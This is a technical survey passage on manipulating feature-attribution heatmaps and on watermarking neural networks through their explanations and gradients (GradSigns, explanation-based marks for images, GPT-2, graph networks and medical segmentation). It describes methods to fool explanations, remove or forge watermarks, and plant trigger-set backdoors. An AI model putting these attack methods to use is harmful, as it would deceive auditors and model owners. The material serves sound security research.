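Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the model alone and altered the image. They chose a target heatmap, usually the one for a different photograph, and adjusted the pixels to minimize

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, h the heatmap, hᵗ the target, and g the network's output. The first term brings the heatmap closer to the target, and the second keeps the output the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. In another, the heatmap showed a sentence stating that it had been manipulated.

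The experiment applied the attack to 100 images for each of six explanation methods on VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, the output typically changed by around 0.001, and the changes to the images were hard to see. The attack also worked on three other networks. The six methods did not include Grad-CAM, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about it.

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness to the curvature of the surface on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. ReLU creates sharp kinks in the surface. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function only while computing the heatmap recovered the original heatmaps for all the methods they considered. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed version directly,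 but with much less success.

### Impossibility results

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that manipulation of this kind is almost always possible in principle. Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, so gender dominates. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add

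1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

to the score. This is zero for every real applicant, so every decision stays the same. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, and a gradient explanation makes gender look negligible.

Real data have many such hidden relationships. Let D be the number of inputs and d the number of directions in which real data vary. The theorem states that for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target heatmap, a second classifier exists that gives identical outputs on all real data but has a heatmap close to the target. Once the values are suitably scaled, its mean squared error from the target is at most d/D. The theorem requires d to be much smaller than D, which researchers widely believe is true of images. It covers the gradient, Gradient × input and one version of LRP. Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to activations instead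 of pixels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but Heo and colleagues showed experimentally that it has the same weakness.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) showed that some explanation methods can fail even when the developer is honest. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. For any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, they proved that such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near the input.

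Completeness can give two models the same score for an input even when they respond differently to changes in it. For example, the single-input functions x and 4x − 3x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With 0 as the baseline, completeness requires the score at x = 1 to be 1 for both. But a small increase in x from there raises the first function and lowers the second, whose slope at that point is −2.

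The theorem describes the worst case, and a particular trained network may behave better. It also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values don't add up to the class score, but lacking completeness doesn't make Grad-CAM more informative about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model on altered inputs.

### Heatmaps as evidence of a model's identity

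The randomization tests show that Grad-CAM's heatmaps can differ between a trained network and a random one. A fingerprint must be much more specific, because it has to distinguish between well-trained networks, and none of the tests compares two of those. Two good classifiers that both rely on the dog in a photograph should have similar heatmaps, even if different companies trained them. Grad-CAM also discards most of the information that could distinguish them.

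A mismatch between heatmaps is also inconclusive. A thief could change a copied model's heatmaps as Heo and colleagues did, losing a point or two of accuracy, and then present the difference as evidence of independent training. Someone could also train an unrelated model to imitate the owner's heatmaps. An owner can use the same kind of training to put a deliberate mark in a model's heatmaps.

When a user trusts both the model and the image, a Grad-CAM heatmap is still a reasonable clue to where the evidence for a prediction lies, as it was for the classifier that confused doctors with nurses. A regulator or judge who can't assume good faith should disturb the highlighted regions and see whether the prediction changes, because that check exposed the altered DenseNet121.

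## Watermarks written into a model's explanations and gradients

Heo and colleagues trained working classifiers to produce misleading heatmaps. An owner can use similar training to write a watermark into a model's explanations. If the explanation depends only on inputs and outputs, the owner can read the mark by querying the model through an online service, without white-box access. Reordering, rescaling or padding the hidden neurons can't erase such a mark, because these changes leave every output the same.

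### GradSigns: a mark in the gradient of the loss

*Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) presented GradSigns, which embeds a watermark in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values, such as the red value of one pixel. A classifier's loss on an image is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss is therefore the gradient of p, a plain gradient heatmap, multiplied by −1/p.

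The owner first prepares four things:

- a string b of N bits
- a random selection of input values, called carriers
- a secret matrix K with a row for each bit, a column for each carrier, and entries between −1 and 1
- a target class, whose images will carry the mark

Let G be the list of gradients at the carriers, averaged over images of the target class. Bit j is 1 if the dot product of G and row j of the matrix is zero or more. The owner sets the bits by adding the bit-writing term of DeepSigns to the training loss, with average gradients in place of average activations.

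With white-box access, the owner calculates the gradients by backpropagation, as in training. Otherwise the owner estimates each one from two queries:

gradient ≈ (loss after adding h to the carrier − original loss) / h

Suppose the loss on an image rises from 0.50000 to 0.50002 when one carrier increases by h = 0.0001. The gradient for that carrier is about 0.2. If a second carrier has a gradient of −0.5 and the matrix row is (0.6, 0.9), the sum is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.33, so the bit is 0.

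For each image, the owner needs one query for the original and one for each carrier, and repeats this for several images. For the 64-bit mark on CIFAR-10, Aramoon and colleagues used 384 carriers and 50 images, or 19,250 queries in total. The queries are ordinary training images with one value changed, so a filter that looks for strange images won't catch them. A service that logs queries might still notice 50 images arriving 385 times each in almost identical form.

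The table shows the accuracy of the three networks they marked. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers and YTF contains faces from YouTube videos.

| Length of the mark | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | YTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 91.2% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| 16 bits | 90.1% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| 32 bits | 90.4% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| 64 bits | 90.5% | 95.3% | 98.6% |

Accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. The CIFAR-10 comparison is approximate because the unwatermarked accuracy comes from the paper that introduced the architecture, not from a network the team trained.

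To test removal, Aramoon and colleagues pruned up to 90% of the weights and then fine-tuned the networks for ten epochs, simulating attackers with different amounts of data. They compared seven watermarks, including the output-layer mark of DeepSigns, and only GradSigns remained detectable on all three datasets. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers flipped at most 2 of the mark's 64 bits, and fine-tuning on adversarial examples flipped at most 5. A service could round its probabilities to hide small changes in the loss. The owner can counter this with a larger step h, which recovered the mark even from probabilities rounded to one decimal place.

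The ownership test is weaker. Aramoon and colleagues treat each bit from an unrelated network as a fair coin toss and accept a false-alarm rate of up to 0.3%, so 44 matching bits out of 64 are enough. They calculated this rate but did not check it on unmarked networks. They recommend deriving the string and the matrix from a hash of the owner's identity, but a forger can still try many keys, and about one in 540 would pass at this threshold. Most of their tests produced few errors, which suggests that the real mark could meet a much stricter threshold.

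### Why mark an explanation instead of a prediction

GradSigns marks real images of a whole class. In *Explanation as a Watermark* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues instead mark the explanation of a few secret inputs. Most marks that work through an online service teach the model to give wrong answers to a trigger set, and Shao and colleagues object to this for two reasons.

Watermarking a model by planting wrong answers has two problems. It is harmful because it puts a backdoor in the model, and an attacker who discovers the trigger can use it to cause errors on purpose. It is also ambiguous as proof of ownership. Every classifier makes mistakes, so a false claimant can collect images that the model gets wrong and present them as a secret trigger set. Shao and colleagues attribute both problems to marks that carry no message and are only present or absent.

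In their method, the owner keeps the correct labels for the trigger inputs and changes the explanation. The explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for its effect on the output. The sign of each score stores one bit.

### From hidden patches to bits

The attribution method adapts LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used technique that hides parts of an input and fits a simple linear formula to the effects. To read a mark of k bits, the owner follows four steps:

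1. Divide the trigger input into k parts, such as patches of an image or words of a text.
2. Make masked copies of the input. In an image, the hidden parts become black. In a text, a symbol for an unknown word replaces them. By default there are k copies, and each hides one part.
3. Run the copies through the model and record a score v for each. For a classifier, v is the probability of the correct class. For a language model, it is the average probability of the correct next tokens.
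4. Calculate the importance of the parts by ridge regression, a form of line fitting that keeps the weights small:

   E = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹ Mᵀv

Each row of M represents one copy, with 0 for a hidden part and 1 for a visible one, and λ is a small constant. A part gives the bit 1 if its importance is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an image has three parts, and the probability of the correct class is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 when the first, second and third parts are hidden in turn. Ignoring λ, the formula gives importances of −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, so the bits are 0 1 1. The model does better without the first part and worse without either of the others.

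Reading the mark needs only queries, but writing it requires gradients. Every step up to the rounding is differentiable, so the owner can calculate how each weight of the network affects each importance score. The owner then fine-tunes a finished model to minimize

loss = loss₀ + r · Σ max(0, ε − EᵢWᵢ)

where loss₀ is the ordinary loss on the training data and the correctly labelled triggers, r sets the strength of the mark, and Wᵢ is 1 or −1 for the desired bit. The second term is zero once every score has the right sign and a size of at least ε. With ε = 0.01, a score of 0.004 with the right sign still costs 0.006, so training keeps pushing it away from zero.

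The margin ε largely determines how well the watermark survives. Shao and colleagues watermarked an image classifier with different margins and then pruned 40% of its neurons. The share of wrong bits was 0.5% with a margin of 0.1, 2% with 0.01, 22.7% with 0.001 and 38% with 0.0001.

### Results for images and text

Shao and colleagues watermarked ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for 100 classes of ImageNet. They tried six kinds of trigger, including random noise, abstract pictures, and ordinary photographs with a black edge or an added patch. The watermark was a picture of the letters "AI", with one bit per pixel. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the six triggers.

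| Images | Without a mark | 64 bits | 256 bits | 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.54% | 90.37–90.53% | 90.11–90.54% | 89.04–90.47% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 76.38% | 75.76–76.04% | 75.60–76.36% | 72.84–76.22% |

At most 1.1% of the bits were wrong in any of these networks. The 1,024-bit mark lowered accuracy on ImageNet by up to 3.5 points, and triggers that resembled normal photographs lowered it the most. In ResNet-18, 3.8% of the bits were wrong with a 3,025-bit mark, but about 40% were wrong with a 3,600-bit mark.

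Shao and colleagues report that their method is nearly 10 points more "harmless" than planting wrong answers when there are 1,024 triggers. That measure includes the trigger images in the test, so planted wrong answers lose points by definition. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with noise triggers, the two methods scored 90.39% and 90.19%. Since their accuracy is nearly the same, the real advantage of Shao's method is that it leaves no backdoor in the model.

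For text, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on four collections and wrote between 32 and 128 bits into the explanation of one training passage. They recovered every bit, but quality fell more than it did for most of the images. A 128-bit mark raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by between 13% and 24%. On the Penn Treebank collection it rose from 39.49 to 48.99. Shao and colleagues do not consider the loss of quality significant, but a developer who had paid to train the model probably would.

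### Testing for a match

Shao and colleagues compare the extracted string with the owner's using Pearson's chi-squared test, which estimates how often two unrelated strings would show an association at least as strong. If this probability, the p-value, is below 0.01, they conclude that the model is a copy. The real marks gave p-values of about 10⁻¹³ for 64 bits and 10⁻²²² for 1,024 bits.

No unmarked model passed, but some came close. The lowest p-value was 0.012, for a CIFAR-10 classifier that matched 59.4% of 256 bits. One unmarked language model had a p-value of 0.013 although it matched 46.9% of 32 bits. This can happen because the chi-squared test detects any association between the strings, including a tendency to disagree. Counting the matching bits, as GradSigns does, avoids that problem.

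The tiny p-values are also valid only if the bits are independent. A two-letter logo has large uniform areas, and neighbouring patches of a photograph often have similar effects on a classifier, so matching bits may cluster. A random string is safer, and Shao and colleagues found it just as easy to embed as the logo. A threshold of 0.01 would wrongly flag about one unrelated model in a hundred, but with a long random string the owner can set a far stricter one.

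A long string doesn't by itself prevent ambiguity. Shao and colleagues argue that a forger's chance of success is 1 in 2ᵏ, because each bit of a randomly chosen trigger is right half the time, but this assumes that the forger has to match a string chosen in advance. Any image produces some string, so a forger could run a picture through a stolen model, read off the bits and claim them. The forger could also use the model's gradients to adjust the picture until its explanation displays a chosen logo. The defence, as with forged activation marks, is to fix the string and the trigger before the model is public.

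### Attempts to remove the mark

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models for 20 epochs, and the share of wrong watermark bits stayed below 15% throughout. They then tested the watermark against attackers who know the method.

| Attack | Wrong bits, ResNet-18 | Wrong bits, GPT-2 | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a second mark | 10.1% | 9.4% | accuracy 75.72% to 69.18%; perplexity 48.99 to 50.29 |
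| Train against the known mark, with guessed triggers | 11.2% | 3.1% | accuracy 75.72% to 73.62%; perplexity almost unchanged |

After the first attack, more than 80% of the attacker's own bits were also readable, so both parties had a mark in the model. In the second, the attacker had guessed the mark but not the trigger inputs. Guessing the mark is plausible if it is a company logo.

A service could also blur the explanation by hiding random parts of every input it receives. Hiding 1% of each image lowered accuracy from about 76% to 65% and made 8% of the watermark bits wrong. Hiding 10% lowered accuracy to 30%, but only about 27% of the bits were wrong.

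The hardest case is a service that returns labels without probabilities. Each masked copy then shows only whether the answer was right, so the owner needs many more copies. With 256 copies each for writing and reading, 43.4% of the mark's 256 bits were wrong, compared with 5.5% when 4,096 copies were used for each.

Neither Shao and colleagues nor Aramoon and colleagues tried training a new network on the marked network's answers, the attack that removed DeepSigns' hidden-layer mark. Both teams assume that a thief lacks the means to train a good model, but copying a model from its answers takes less data and expertise than building one from scratch.

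### Graph neural networks: showing agreement instead of the mark

A graph neural network makes predictions about linked items, such as products that people often buy together. Each layer combines the data of an item, called a node, with the data of its neighbours. Downer, Shi and colleagues (2025) adapted Shao and colleagues' idea to these networks in *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection*. They object that the original method needs an agreed "true" watermark to compare against, so people can dispute whose string is the true one, and a third party has to settle the dispute.

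Their explanation gives a score to each node feature, such as a word in a product's reviews. For every pair of nodes, they measure how similar the two are in each feature and how similar the network's predictions for them are. They then use ridge regression to estimate how well similarity in each feature accounts for similarity in the predictions.

The owner chooses several secret groups of training nodes, four by default, and trains the network so that the signs of their explanations follow the same secret pattern. The penalty has the same form as Shao and colleagues' penalty. Because the explanations follow one pattern, they also agree with one another, so the owner can prove the watermark is present by showing the groups without revealing the pattern.

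The judge counts the features on which all the explanations have the same sign. If signs were random, four explanations would agree on a feature with probability 2 × 0.5⁴ = 1/8. In the Amazon Photo dataset, where nodes have 745 features, that gives about 93 agreements on average, with a standard deviation of 9. By the paper's formula, the owner should mark about 94 features to stand out clearly. Real signs aren't quite random, so the judge also draws 1,000 random sets of four groups, counts their agreements, and calculates

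z = (agreements in the claimed groups − average) / standard deviation

If the average is 93 and the claimed groups agree on 140 features, z is about 5.2. The judge accepts a claim whose p-value is below 0.01.

Downer and colleagues tested four architectures on graphs of products, scientific papers, researchers and Reddit posts, and the p-value was below 0.001 in every case. Their table shows higher accuracy for the marked networks in most cases, by up to 4.8 points. The columns may be swapped, since the same paper reports that larger or more numerous marked groups slightly reduce accuracy. If so, the mark lowers accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Training with the mark took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long.

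In the main tests, pruning weakened the mark only once accuracy had also fallen. The mark survived at least 25 epochs of fine-tuning at a tenth of the original learning rate. At the full rate it disappeared quickly, though accuracy on the original training data also dropped. Two simpler architectures did worse, each losing the mark under fine-tuning on one dataset and under pruning on another.

A more serious gap in the security argument is that a forger could pass the test by trying random groups. Any groups with a p-value below 0.01 pass, and because the judge compares them with random groups, about one random set in a hundred qualifies. Someone with the network and its data could therefore find a passing set in roughly 100 tries. Downer and colleagues prove that finding the groups with the highest possible agreement is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in the worst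 case. They also calculate that a random guess is very unlikely to overlap much with the owner's groups. Neither result prevents this forgery, because the forger needs neither the best groups nor the owner's. A stricter threshold helps only a little, because Downer and colleagues design the mark for a p-value of 10⁻⁵, which a computer could match by testing about 100,000 sets. As with other forgeable marks, the owner would need dated evidence. The owner's groups also stop being secret once the owner has shown them to anyone who might reuse them.

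### StealthMark: a QR code in a medical explanation

*StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended explanation marks to medical segmentation, in which a model labels each pixel of a scan as, for example, organ or background. The model gives every pixel a probability, and a threshold turns the probabilities into a mask. On images that contain a subtle trigger, the marked model raises its lowest background probabilities or lowers its highest foreground ones without crossing the threshold, so the mask stays the same. A detector recognises this pattern, and LIME then produces a scannable QR code. Explanations of clean images look normal.

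The tests covered heart scans, heart ultrasound, retina photographs and colonoscopy images, with five segmentation models. On SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, verification succeeded more than 95% of the time, and two standard measures of quality fell by less than 1%. The method fails if the service returns only masks.

The QR code makes the result easy to read, but its size makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The detector only decides whether an output comes from a triggered image, so the model itself may provide little more than a yes or no. How often unmarked models set off the detector therefore matters more than how many squares the code has.

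### The cost to the explanation

All of these methods keep the model's answers close to what they would have been without the watermark, but explanations of the marked inputs then serve to identify the model's owner rather than to show why the model gave its answer. For example, someone who asked why a marked classifier recognised a frog in a trigger photograph would get a picture of the letters "AI".

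That picture would be accurate, unlike the manipulated heatmaps of Heo and colleagues. The method of Shao and colleagues trains the model to respond differently to missing patches, so hiding a patch does change the probability as the attribution indicates. But the picture shows behaviour that the owner added for their own purposes, and the features that would normally distinguish a frog are hard to find in it.

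How much this matters depends on whether users will want the marked inputs explained. Noise images and abstract pictures are harmless triggers, since nobody needs to know why a classifier labelled them. Downer and colleagues mark real nodes, about 2% of the training nodes by default, and a user might well want to know why the network classified one of those products as it did. GradSigns affects the most users, because its mark is an average over ordinary images of a whole class. It could change the gradient heatmap of any airplane image in CIFAR-10, at up to 384 of the 3,072 input values. Aramoon and colleagues did not compare heatmaps before and after marking. Shao and colleagues did not check whether the explanations of ordinary images stayed the same, although they found that the second-to-last layer's activations barely changed.

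Yu and colleagues justify their need for probabilities by noting that clinics adjust the threshold to suit the diagnosis. But a triggered scan is certain to keep its mask only at the threshold the owner assumed. If a clinic lowers the threshold to avoid missing tumours, the raised background probabilities could cross it, and the mask would then show tissue that isn't there. The owner can limit this danger by keeping triggers out of clinical images, which requires a trigger that no scanner produces by accident.
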